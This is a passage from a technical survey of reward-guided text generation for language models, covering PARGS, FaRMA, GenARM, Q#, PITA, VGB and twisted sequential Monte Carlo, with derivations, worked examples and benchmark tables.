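PARGS's reward model also had more training. For the summaries, Rashid and colleagues started from a reward model already trained on complete responses and gave it an additional epoch on prefixes. They varied the number of prefixes, expressed here as a multiple of the number of complete responses:

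| Prefixes in the training set | Average reward on summaries | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.64 | 1 |
| 1.5× | 2.32 | 1.5 |
| 2× | 2.36 | 2 |
| 3× | 2.23 | 3 |

With the smallest training set, PARGS was barely better than ARGS. Adding 50% more data produced nearly the whole gain, and further data added nothing. The reward model may need a certain number of prefixes before the noise in their labels averages out, but the longer training itself may have helped. The experiment did not include an ARGS reward model trained on complete responses for the same extra time.

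A later experiment by some of the same researchers makes the size of the effect more doubtful. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the summarisation test with Llama 3.2 1B as both the base model and the starting point for the reward models. With these models, PARGS scored 1.56 (standard error 0.19) and ARGS scored 1.46 (standard error 0.16), which reduced PARGS's lead from 0.79 to 0.10.

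Another weakness is that PARGS learns how often a beginning wins when the writers of the preference data finish it, and the base model might finish it much better or worse. Rashid and colleagues regard this independence from the base model as an advantage, since the same guide can steer a new base model without new rollouts, whereas the scorers of Mudgal and colleagues learn from the base model's own completions. The poor results for CD-FUDGE in the table seem to support them. But CD-FUDGE should at least have beaten ARGS, whose prefix scores have no training target, so its score of 0.32 may be due more to how well that scorer was trained than to the use of rollouts. Value Augmented Sampling also learns from such rollouts, and it did well on summaries.

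### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues also criticises PARGS on theoretical grounds. Suppose the best response to a prompt begins the same way as two bad ones. In the preference data, the best response beats a mediocre one that begins differently, and the mediocre one beats each of the bad ones. The shared beginning wins only one of these three comparisons, so PARGS gives it a lower score than the beginning of the mediocre response.

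Rashid and colleagues also object to using mean values, because a prefix with a low mean value may still lead to the best response. The same concern motivates ILQL.

The proposed method, FaRMA ("faster reward model for alignment"), scores a prefix by the reward of its best possible completion. Nobody can search all completions, but the best completion of a prefix is also the best completion of one of its one-token extensions. The score V should therefore satisfy

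V(s) = max over z of V(s, z)

Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a second loss, ½ [V(s) − max V(s, z)]², on prefixes s cut from the preferred responses. The second loss needs no preference labels. Like CD-Q, it passes information back from the ends of responses, but it takes the maximum over the next tokens z instead of the average. The guide scores the whole vocabulary at once, so each generated token takes one call to the guide instead of ten.

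Rashid and colleagues prove that under ideal training, no prefix scores higher than one that leads to the best response. This is a weak guarantee, because a guide that gives every prefix the same score also meets it. The ideal scores may be almost equal near the start of a response, because nearly any opening can be retracted and followed by an excellent answer, and the maximum includes that continuation however unlikely the base model is to write it. If so, useful guidance depends on the trained network falling short of the ideal, for example by failing to account for continuations that never occur in its data.

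FaRMA did well in practice. The table gives average rewards for 100 summaries by Llama 3.2 1B and 50 dialogue replies by Pythia 2.8B. CARDS samples short segments of text until an ordinary reward model scores one above a threshold.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Minutes to write the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.98 | 1.18 | 2 |
| CD | 1.15 | 1.24 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 1.41 | 32 |
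| PARGS | 1.56 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 1.92 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 1.92 | 2 |

The gain in speed is certain. The gain in reward over PARGS is fairly clear for summaries but within the margin of error for dialogue. The experiment changed both the training target and the guide's architecture, so it cannot show that the best-completion target caused the improvement. On dialogue, CARDS had the highest reward of the methods that leave the base model frozen, which is more evidence that a whole-response reward model can work when it scores segments rather than tokens.

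### GenARM: building the reward out of token scores

Xu and colleagues keep the training data whole and change the form of the reward model. Their guide is a language model, π_r, and the reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses, multiplying the reward by a constant. The result looks like DPO's loss without the reference model. A DPO-trained model only yields a reward in combination with the model it started from, while this guide's scores stand alone and can steer any base model with the same vocabulary. The sampling rule is

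new probability ∝ π_ref(z | s) × π_r(z | s)^λ

The theorem about arbitrary prefix scores does not apply to GenARM. An ordinary reward model can put the whole reward on the last token, but GenARM's next-token probabilities must add up to one after every prefix, so the reward cannot be spread across tokens arbitrarily. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written in GenARM's form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and that only one π_r fits each reward function. Enough preferences over whole responses would therefore determine every token's score.

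The proof also shows how to interpret the scores, because the matching π_r gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). The probability of a prefix is therefore proportional to the sum of exp(r) over all its completions. This sum resembles the soft value, but it weights all completions equally, while the soft value weights them by their probability under the base model. The theorem guarantees that the guide can represent the right distribution over complete responses, but not that sampling token by token will produce it, for the same reason that emulated fine-tuning is only approximate.

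Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with ARGS using the same LLaMA-7B base model, the same Anthropic data and the reward model published with ARGS. In GPT-4 evaluations on 300 prompts, GenARM beat ARGS by 65% to 26%. It also narrowly beat DPO, by 48% to 45%, whereas ARGS lost to DPO by 24% to 71%. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, and ARGS took 7.7. Additional training is less likely to explain GenARM's advantage over ARGS than the results for PARGS, because in a separate comparison of training time, one epoch on the same data took only 4% longer for GenARM's guide than for an ordinary reward model.

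Some of the improvement may come from an effectively lower sampling temperature rather than from preferences. The guide starts as a copy of the base model, so before any preference training, the sampling rule at λ = 1 would square the base model's probabilities. This is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which often improves text by itself.

A small guide can also steer a large model. With a 7-billion-parameter guide, GenARM closed more than 70% of the gap on AlpacaEval 2 between the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and its DPO-trained version, measured by win rate against the smallest Tulu model. Measured by raw win rate against GPT-4, it closed about half of the gap. GenARM beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons at every size, but best-of-16 had the higher length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short replies, which the adjustment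 rewards.

Using one guide for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, GenARM balanced the two goals better than averaging the weights of two DPO-trained models, and about as well as reinforcement learning with a separate training run for each balance. Running a separate guide for every goal requires more compute as goals are added, so later work adapts a single guide to the user's preferences. *PARM* (2025) does this by mixing small sets of the guide's parameters according to the weight on each goal, and *UniARM* (2026) also adapts a single guide.

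## Q#: which value is optimal, and which prefixes to train on

CD-Q and Value Augmented Sampling both use the mean value as the guide's score and train the guide only on responses by the unsteered base model. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the mean value is the wrong target if the aim is the tilted distribution over whole responses, and that a guide trained on the base model's prefixes may be inaccurate on the prefixes that steering produces. Their method, Q# (pronounced "Q-sharp"), changes both the target and the training data.

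### Working back from the end of a response

Exact token-by-token steering requires the average of exp(λ r) over the base model's completions. Working backwards from the end of a response gives the same result and also shows what the soft value measures.

Let V(s) be the best result that steering can achieve from prefix s, counted as the expected final reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence of the remaining tokens. Once the response is complete, V is simply its reward. One token earlier, the best next-token distribution π maximises

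Σ π(z | s) · V(s, z) − (1/λ) · KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s))

This is the objective behind the tilted distribution again, with V(s, z) in place of the reward. Its solution is π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · exp(λ V(s, z)), and the maximum it reaches is the logarithm of the normalising sum, divided by λ. Therefore

exp(λ V(s)) = Σ π_ref(z | s) · exp(λ V(s, z))

The right-hand side is the base model's average of exp(λ V) one token later. Applying the equation again and again until the response ends gives

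V(s) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ r)]

where E averages over the base model's completions of s. This is the soft value.

The derivation works because adding token z to prefix s always produces the same new prefix. In a game with dice, where one move can lead to several positions, the equation would contain the exponential of an average instead of an average of exponentials, and the steps would no longer combine into one simple formula. Zhou and colleagues credit the result to work going back to 2018.

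CD-Q's Bellman identity has the same form but averages the values themselves. The resulting value is the expected reward if the base model writes the rest of the response without steering, whereas the soft value accounts for steering at every later token.

### A safe token and a risky one

Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens. The safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5. After the risky token, the base model makes one more choice, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. At a temperature of 0.1, λ is 10:

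| Next token | Mean value | Average of exp(10r) | Soft value | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 148 | 0.50 | 1.3% |
| Risky | 0.5 | 11,014 | 0.93 | 98.7% |

Both tokens have the same mean value, so guidance based on mean values leaves each with a probability of 50%. The optimal policy almost always picks the risky token because it can then steer toward the continuation with a reward of 1. The risky token's soft value is 0.93 rather than 1 because forcing that second choice adds about 0.69 to the KL divergence, which reduces the value by 0.07 at this temperature.

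The mean-value guide does steer the second choice correctly, so its expected reward is 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the optimum. With the KL penalty subtracted, the scores are 0.72 and 0.86.

Zhou and colleagues use a more extreme case. One branch always gives 0.1, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. As λ grows, the mean-value guide settles on the first branch, while the optimum reaches the reward of 1. They also argue that the mean-value guide moves further from the base model than the optimum does if the base model rarely takes the first branch. Their calculation leaves out the KL divergence from the optimum's second choice, which adds log 20, or about 3. When it is included, the claim holds only if the base model takes the first branch less than about 5% of the time.

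### When the mean value is good enough

If the guide steers a single choice and the base model writes everything afterwards, the risky token's average reward is 0.5, so the mean value is the right score. The mean and soft values are also close when λ is small, because the soft value is then roughly the mean plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward. At λ = 1, the optimal policy picks the risky token only 53% of the time.

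The soft value is also more sensitive than the mean to errors in the estimated chance of rare successes. If a guide wrongly gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of 1 to a prefix that always leads to a reward of 0, the prefix's estimated mean value rises from 0 to 0.001, but its soft value at λ = 10 rises from 0 to 0.31. A developer who doubts the guide's estimates of these chances may prefer the mean.

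When correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, the two scores rank prefixes in the same order. If p is the chance of success, then exp(λ V) = 1 + p(e^λ − 1), which rises with p. Choosing the best of several blocks therefore gives the same result with either score. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Q#, ranked blocks of mathematical reasoning by the mean value.

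Tokenwise steering depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so the choice still matters there. These are the probabilities for the earlier three-token example at λ = 10:

| Next token | Base probability | Chance of a good ending | With the mean value | With the soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

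The KL divergence for this step is 1.47 with the mean value and 0.34 with the soft value. At this strength, the soft-value rule gives almost the same probabilities as FUDGE, and raising λ further barely changes them. With the mean value, raising λ moves the sampler closer to always choosing the top-scoring token.

### Starting with the steered model, finishing with the base model

The second objection comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy a teacher. A learner trained only on the teacher's behaviour sees only the situations the teacher encounters, but its own mistakes can lead it into situations it hasn't trained on. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the resulting error can grow with the square of the number of steps. The DAgger algorithm reduces this to linear growth by letting the learner act and asking the teacher what to do in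 each situation the learner reaches. In a later variant, AggreVaTe, the learner starts each attempt and the teacher finishes it.

Q# collects its data in a similar way:

1. The program picks a random switching point, and the base model writes up to that point under the current guide's steering.
2. The base model writes the rest without steering.
3. The program records the final reward as the training target for every prefix after the switch.
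4. It adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the guide and starts again.

The steered beginning trains the guide on the kind of prefix that occurs in use. The ending must be unsteered because the soft value is defined by the base model's completions. Prefixes from before the switch get no target, because steering influenced the text that followed them and their rewards would be too high. As in Value Augmented Sampling, the base model never changes, so old examples remain valid.

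In the mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per question from the base model alone for the first round. They left out questions that the model always or never solved. For the second round, they sampled again with the guide, combined the two sets and trained a new guide from scratch. A third round brought no major improvement.

The Q# paper also proves that, over many rounds, the average shortfall from the optimum shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the guide's network can represent the true reward distributions and that its training procedure keeps prediction errors low over the rounds. It also uses a modified algorithm that inserts a random token at the switching point. The bound on the shortfall is proportional to vocabulary size and gets worse when the base model rarely succeeds. For prefixes from which success is impossible, one term contains a factor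 of e^λ, or about 22,000 at λ = 10. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges but gives little indication of how many rounds a real language model needs.

### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

A guide could learn the average of exp(λ r) directly, but it would then be valid for only one λ. At λ = 10, a few successes would also dominate a squared-error loss, because a reward of 1 gives a target of 22,026 while a reward of 0 gives a target of 1.

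Q# instead learns how likely each possible reward is when the base model completes a prefix. For right-or-wrong tasks, the guide predicts a single probability and is trained with the same loss as FUDGE's classifier. For other rewards, the guide can divide the scale into bins and predict a probability for each. The loss is then the negative log of the probability it gave to the bin containing the observed reward.

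The program computes the average of exp(λ r) from these probabilities during generation, with whatever λ the user chooses. For the risky token, the guide would learn "0 or 1, with equal chance", which gives a soft value of 0.62 at λ = 1 and 0.93 at λ = 10 without any retraining. A mean-value guide also works with any λ, but a guide trained on the soft value for one λ would not. The choice of λ is still limited in practice, because the prefixes in the second round came from steering at a particular strength, and a much larger λ may lead to prefixes unlike any in the training data.

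### Star graphs: correcting a learned shortcut

The first experiment uses a puzzle in which several paths of equal length start from one central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections, the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path from start to goal. Only the first step is difficult, since every later node has just one continuation. Models trained to predict the next token learn the shortcut of picking a first node at random and following its path to the end. With five paths, they are right one time in five.

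Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 graphs, where they learned the shortcut, and then tried to correct it with another 200,000. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, give the accuracies on new graphs, in per cent:

| Method | 2 paths of length 5 | 5 paths of length 5 | 3 paths of length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.9 | 19.8 | 33.2 |
| REINFORCE (reinforcement learning) | 49.2 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
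| DPO | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RPO (a variant of DPO) | 49.7 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Mean-value guide | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Q# | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.6 |

Fine-tuning never removed the shortcut, and DPO lowered the probability of both correct and incorrect paths. Zhou and colleagues suspect that transformers have difficulty unlearning a shortcut. A separate guide avoids this problem because the base model does not have to unlearn anything.

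The older mean-value method solved the puzzle as well as Q# did and was slightly more accurate on the two larger graphs. The experiment therefore supports using a guide but doesn't support either of the two objections. The rewards were 1 or 0, so both scores rank the candidates in the same order. Q#'s guide learned from a fixed set of pairs, each with one correct path and one shortcut path, so the experiment did not test repeated data collection.

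### Mathematics: similar accuracy, much less divergence

For the mathematics tests, Zhou and colleagues steered two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with a 1-billion-parameter guide at λ = 10. The guide scores the 20 most likely tokens. Each score depends on the prefix and one candidate, but the program evaluates all 20 in a single pass by preventing the candidates from influencing one another. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, in per cent, and the KL divergence from the base model:

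| Base model and test | Unsteered | Mean value | Q# | KL, mean value | KL, Q# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q# was more accurate than the mean-value guide in all four cases, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and the MATH sample has 500, so any one of these differences could be chance. The difference in KL divergence is much larger, as the three-token example predicts for right-or-wrong rewards. As λ increased on validation questions, the mean-value guide's divergence grew quickly and its accuracy eventually fell below the unsteered model's, while Q# stayed stable. The soft value's clearest practical benefit here is that λ needs less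 careful tuning.

A small guide also helped much larger models. On MATH, the 1-billion-parameter guide raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. With a majority vote over eight answers, the smaller guide raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5%. The older Llama 3 70B improved only from 45.6% to 46.4% on single answers, and its majority-vote accuracy did not improve.

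The guide was more useful for ranking finished answers than for choosing tokens. Using it to pick the best of eight unsteered solutions by Llama 3 8B on GSM8K gave 85.9% accuracy, against 78.4% for one steered solution. Steering all eight solutions raised accuracy only to 86.0%. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-8 reached 54.0% with or without steering. Generating one steered solution still takes less compute than generating eight solutions.

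To see which parts of the training mattered, Zhou and colleagues compared several versions on validation questions:

| Training of the guide | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One round, only the first prefix after the switch | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| One round, squared error instead of a distribution | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| One round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| Two rounds | 83.5 | 68.5 |

The second round, which tests the objection about training data, added just over one point. That gain may come partly from having more data, because the round also enlarged the training set and the experiment did not include a guide trained on the same number of extra samples from the unsteered model. Training on every prefix after the switch made a bigger difference than the second round.

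### Is the exact optimum intractable?

Rashid and colleagues justify PARGS's mixture of policies by arguing that no tractable token-by-token policy can match a single policy that is optimal over whole responses. They reason that computing the optimal policy's exact next-token probabilities requires summing over every possible completion.

The quantity needed for optimal steering is infeasible to compute exactly, but it is an average over the base model's completions, so it can be estimated from samples. A guide trained on those samples can then predict it for new prefixes. Steering with this guide is only approximately optimal, but the guide approximates a single, well-defined target, which PARGS lacks.

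*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes another way to learn the soft value, based on the same property of log-ratios as emulated fine-tuning. Developers train the log-ratio of two language models as a reward model, using labels only for complete responses. The running total of the log-ratio over a prefix gives that prefix's soft value.

As with FUDGE, the soft value is hard to estimate when success is very rare. If one completion in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, that one completion accounts for 96% of the average of exp(λ r) at λ = 10. Sixteen samples would usually miss it, and the estimated soft value would then be 0 instead of 0.31.

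Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already estimated soft values from samples in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, but for reasoning steps rather than tokens. They sampled 16 completions from each step of a mathematical solution, computed the soft value and trained a model to predict it. When they used the model to pick the best of several solutions, accuracy was about 1% higher on GSM8K and 2% to 3% higher on MATH than with earlier ways of scoring steps. Since the rewards were 1 or 0, exact soft values would rank the steps the same way as exact mean values. The improvement over mean-value labels must therefore come from how the labels affected training.

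### Later work on repeated training

PITA collects prefixes as Q# does but trains on comparisons instead of rewards. After the switch, the base model writes several random completions and one greedy completion, and the guide learns to predict how often a random completion is preferred to the greedy one. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the log-odds of that preference equal to the difference in reward. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, PITA scored 77.1% and Q# with true right-or-wrong labels scored 78.4%. When Bobbili and colleagues gave Q# a reward model trained on preferences, it scored 67.2%, below the unsteered model's 69.1%. Q#'s better target does not help if the reward is unreliable, and its own experiments all used tasks where a program can check the answer.

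Liu, Li and colleagues also retrain the guide on text from the steered model, but they let the steered model finish each response and use the average rewards of these completions as targets. Unlike mean values, these targets account for continued steering, but they overcorrect because they leave out the KL penalty. In the example with the safe and risky tokens, the optimal policy at λ = 2 picks the risky token 61% of the time. A first-round guide based on mean values would lead to picking it 50% of the time, and one retrained on steered completions would raise that to 68%.

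Zhang and colleagues show that the right target can also be computed from steered completions, using a different formula. If the completions come from the optimal steered model, the soft value is −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λ r)], which puts extra weight on low rewards instead of high ones. For the risky token at λ = 10, this again gives 0.93.

The plain average worked well in practice. On the Anthropic dialogue data, with Llama 3 8B and a search over blocks, the average reward was 2.82 after one round of training, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. Each round used four responses per prompt, and using five in the first round improved the reward only slightly. This suggests that the second round's gain came from the new prefixes and not only from more data, although a fairer test would have doubled the number of first-round responses. On summaries, the second round raised the reward only from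 4.25 to 4.3. Liu and colleagues estimate that the two-round method takes eight times as much training computation as Value Augmented Sampling and half as much as DPO.

Another of their experiments suggests that the best training text need not come from the model being steered. They trained one guide on responses by the safety-trained Llama 3 8B and another on responses by a version without its safeguards, then used each guide with both models. The table shows how often the models responded safely to 200 prompts designed to get around safety training, in per cent:

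| Base model | No guide | Guide trained on the safe model | Guide trained on the unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 92.9 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
| Unsafe model | 65.3 | 81.0 | 86.2 |

The guide trained on the unsafe model did better in both cases, though for the safe model the difference was about three prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the unsafe model's responses were more varied. A model that rarely writes anything harmful also provides few examples of what a guide should avoid.

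A guide may fail on unfamiliar prompts as well as unfamiliar prefixes. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a mean-value guide did not meaningfully improve Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 prompts from the Anthropic data. Changing the reward model, the guidance strength, the amount of training data or the guide's architecture did not help. One explanation the paper offers is that the model responds very differently to the training and test prompts, so the guide's estimates do not carry over. Collecting more prefixes from the steered model would not fix this if the prompts stayed the same.

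## VGB: small errors in the guide, and backtracking to correct them

Every trained guide has small errors, and tokenwise steering uses its scores at every token, so these errors can add up over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues worked out when this happens and proposed VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), a sampler that can delete tokens it has already written.

A perfect guide scores each partial response s by A(s), the average of exp(λ r) over the base model's completions of s. Steering token by token with A(s) reproduces the tilted distribution exactly, which leaves no errors to correct. If responses are either right or wrong, A(s) can be the probability that the base model completes s correctly.

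Tokenwise steering also avoids the exponential growth in attempts that comes with sampling whole responses and rejecting the bad ones. Suppose the base model writes a, b and c with equal probability, and a response is acceptable only if it contains no c. A 100-token response is acceptable with probability (2/3)^100, so rejecting whole responses takes about 4 × 10^17 attempts. Rejecting one token at a time takes about 1.5 attempts per token, or 150 in total. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that without scores for prefixes, no method can avoid this kind of exponential growth in general.

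### A 10% error that grows with length

Now suppose that the guide overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε and is otherwise exact. The letter a is acceptable, but a and b should each appear half the time. The error raises the probability of a to (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at every step, which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1.

Total variation distance measures the damage as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In 1,000 tokens, the target distribution produces 500 a's on average and the faulty sampler 524, both with a standard deviation of about 16. The faulty sampler produces 512 or more a's about 78% of the time, compared with 23% for the target, so the distance is about 0.55 under the normal approximation. For 100 tokens, the same approximation gives only about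 0.19. The distance grows roughly with the square root of the length until it approaches 1.

Every response in this example still meets the constraint, so a user who needs just one acceptable text loses nothing. However, the responses are less representative of what the base model would have written under the constraint. In a second version of the example, which uses the KL-regularised objective, the shortfall from the optimum grows in proportion to the length.

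### A score that arrives one token late

A guide can also contain almost all the right information and still be useless for choosing tokens. Suppose the base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and λ equals the length of the response. The optimal policy then writes a 1 at 73% of positions. Now suppose the guide scores each prefix with the correct value of the prefix one token shorter. Its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it gives both possible next tokens the same score.

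Both candidates for the next token now get the same score, because the guide's output does not yet depend on which one the sampler picks. The sampler therefore reproduces the base model exactly, and half of its tokens are 1s. The guide's score does show whether the previous token was a good choice, but an ordinary sampler can no longer change that token.

Such delays are plausible in practice, since it is often easier to judge a finished sentence or line of code than one missing its last token. Rohatgi and colleagues built a synthetic task in which the correctness of a choice was hard to learn at first but obvious one token later, and trained guides learned the later signal first.

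### Why consistent scores do not build up error

Errors accumulate only if the guide's scores disagree with one another. Write Â(s) for the guide's estimate of A(s), and call the scores consistent if they satisfy the Bellman identity behind CD-Q:

Â(s) = Σ π_ref(z | s) · Â(s, z)

The tokenwise sampler divides π_ref(z | s) · Â(s, z) by the sum on the right. If that sum equals Â(s), multiplying the probabilities over a whole response y cancels every intermediate score and leaves

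π_ref(y | x) · Â(y) / Â(x)

Only the scores of the prompt x and the finished response remain, so the sampler is exact for a slightly different reward, and the error does not depend on the length of the response. If every score is within a factor κ of the truth, the total variation distance from the target distribution is at most √(2 log κ).

The guide that overrates a is inconsistent. At ε = 0.1, its scores for the next token average 1.05 times the true value of the prefix, but its score for the prefix is either 1 or 1.1 times the true value. Ordinary regression on rollouts doesn't force the prefix's score to match the average of the next-token scores.

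A guide defined as the ratio of a tuned model's probabilities to the base model's is automatically consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why such implicit value functions steered single tokens better than separately trained ones in earlier experiments. Proxy-tuning's guide is not guaranteed to be consistent, because its ratio does not include the large model that writes the text.

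### VGB as a walk on the tree of prefixes

VGB keeps the inconsistent guide and changes the sampler. It moves around the same kind of tree that PPO-MCTS searches, here with the prompt at the root and complete responses as the leaves. Ordinary sampling only moves away from the root. VGB can also move back:

1. The walk starts at the prompt.
2. At each step, it stays where it is with probability one half. This prevents it from alternating forever between odd and even lengths.
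3. Otherwise, it either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding z is π_ref(z | s) · Â(s, z), as in tokenwise steering, and the weight for deleting is Â(s). The program divides by the total to get probabilities.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the program returns the current text if it is complete, and otherwise starts again.

At the prompt the walk can only add a token, and at a complete response it can only delete one.

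With the late score, when the walk moves from a prefix ending in 0, it deletes that token 65% of the time, compared with 41% for a 1 in the same position. The score therefore helps to remove bad tokens, although it was useless for choosing a token.

The walk produces complete responses in the right proportions even when the intermediate scores are wrong. The branch between s and (s, z) has weight π_ref(s, z) · Â(s, z), where π_ref(s, z) is the probability of the whole lengthened prefix. VGB chooses among the branches at each prefix in proportion to these weights, so in the long run it visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its branches. A complete response y has only one branch, with weight π_ref(y) · Â(y). If Â(y) is the true reward for every complete response, the walk visits complete responses in exactly the proportions of the tilted distribution. Errors in the intermediate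 scores affect only how long the walk takes to settle.

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. Their walk turns rough counts of a problem's solutions into accurate random samples of those solutions.

### What is guaranteed, and on which prefixes the guide must be accurate

The main theorem assumes the exact reward for complete responses and a guide that is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value on every prefix. For a response of H tokens, the number of steps grows as H² · (1 + ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the remaining error adds only a fixed number of steps. A run ends at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so repeating runs until one does brings the total to about H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses reduces this to H².

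VGB's running time is still quadratic even with a perfect guide. The weights for adding each possible next token then sum to exactly the weight for deleting the last one, so in the middle of a response the walk is as likely to delete a token as to add one.

A trained guide is unlikely to be accurate on every prefix, so a second theorem requires only that the guide's overestimates and underestimates both be small on average over prefixes drawn from the target distribution. The theorem does not require the exact final reward, but its bound on the number of steps grows as H⁵ and its guarantee is weaker. Except for responses that together hold a small fraction δ of the target's probability, VGB makes no response more than 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times rarer than it is under the target.

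The condition concerns prefixes from the target, while guides such as CD-FUDGE are trained on the base model's prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that accuracy on the base model's prefixes is not enough. In their counterexample, a good response starts with H/2 zeros and continues with a secret sequence of the same length. The base model chooses 0s and 1s at random, so it almost never writes the opening zeros. A guide can contain no information about the secret sequence and still have an average error of only 2^(−H/2) on the base model's text. Half of the target's probability lies on the one response that contains the secret, and no sampler that relies on this guide can find it except by chance. This strengthens Q#'s argument for retraining on guided prefixes, since here better sampling cannot make up for the missing training data.

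### Brackets, Python tests and a forbidden letter

In the experiments, VGB stopped at the first complete response it reached. The theorems do not cover this early stopping, which saves time but can bias the output.

The most detailed test used strings of 32 correctly nested round and square brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, then had it complete a string that began with 16 round ones. They trained the guide on 10,000 of the model's completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method, without using the true reward. Steps are counted as moves for VGB and as sampled tokens for the block methods.

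| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Tokenwise steering | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates, one token at a time | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| Sampling among 32 blocks of 8 tokens by score | 69.3% | 132 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

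Always keeping the top-scoring candidate gave accurate but repetitive output, while VGB's output was both accurate and varied. VGB's momentum version makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps by four-fifths.

However, a program can check brackets, so a user could rerun tokenwise steering until an answer passes. At 58% accuracy, this takes about 29 steps per correct answer. The case for VGB therefore depends on how well its answers represent the target distribution.

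Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on 12 difficult openings, using the true reward at the end so that every answer was correct. They compared the positions of opening brackets in each method's answers with those in the base model's correct answers. VGB matched more closely than tokenwise steering on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum version did no better than tokenwise steering. VGB averaged about 416 steps. Sampling from the base model until an answer was correct, which is the simplest way to get the exact distribution, took about 604, so VGB saved only about a third of the steps at this length.

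In the second test, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote a test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths better than tokenwise steering did, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. The types of object in the lists and the share of distinct answers (37.4% and 37.0%) were about the same. VGB was more accurate than tokenwise steering when the guide used the average of the base model's hidden states over the response so far, but not when it used only the last token's state.

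In the third test, the same model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". Without steering, it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Instead of a trained guide, the test used a score of 0 for any text containing an "e" and otherwise α raised to the number of tokens remaining, where α is a constant between 0.1 and 0.5. In tokenwise steering α cancels out, so the method only forbids tokens containing an "e". It produced a story about "two hamburgars" because it could not go back and choose another food. VGB can go back, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent across a broad range of α.

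### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Another way to recover from a bad token is to write many responses at once and drop the ones that turn out badly. Zhao and colleagues do this with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, in which the "twist" is the guide's estimate Â. The program keeps K partial responses, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** It adds one token to each particle, drawn from a proposal distribution q, which may be the base model.
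2. **Weight.** It gives each particle the weight [π_ref(z | s) / q(z | s)] · [Â(s, z) / Â(s)].
3. **Resample.** It draws K particles with replacement in proportion to their weights, so promising ones are copied and poor ones disappear.

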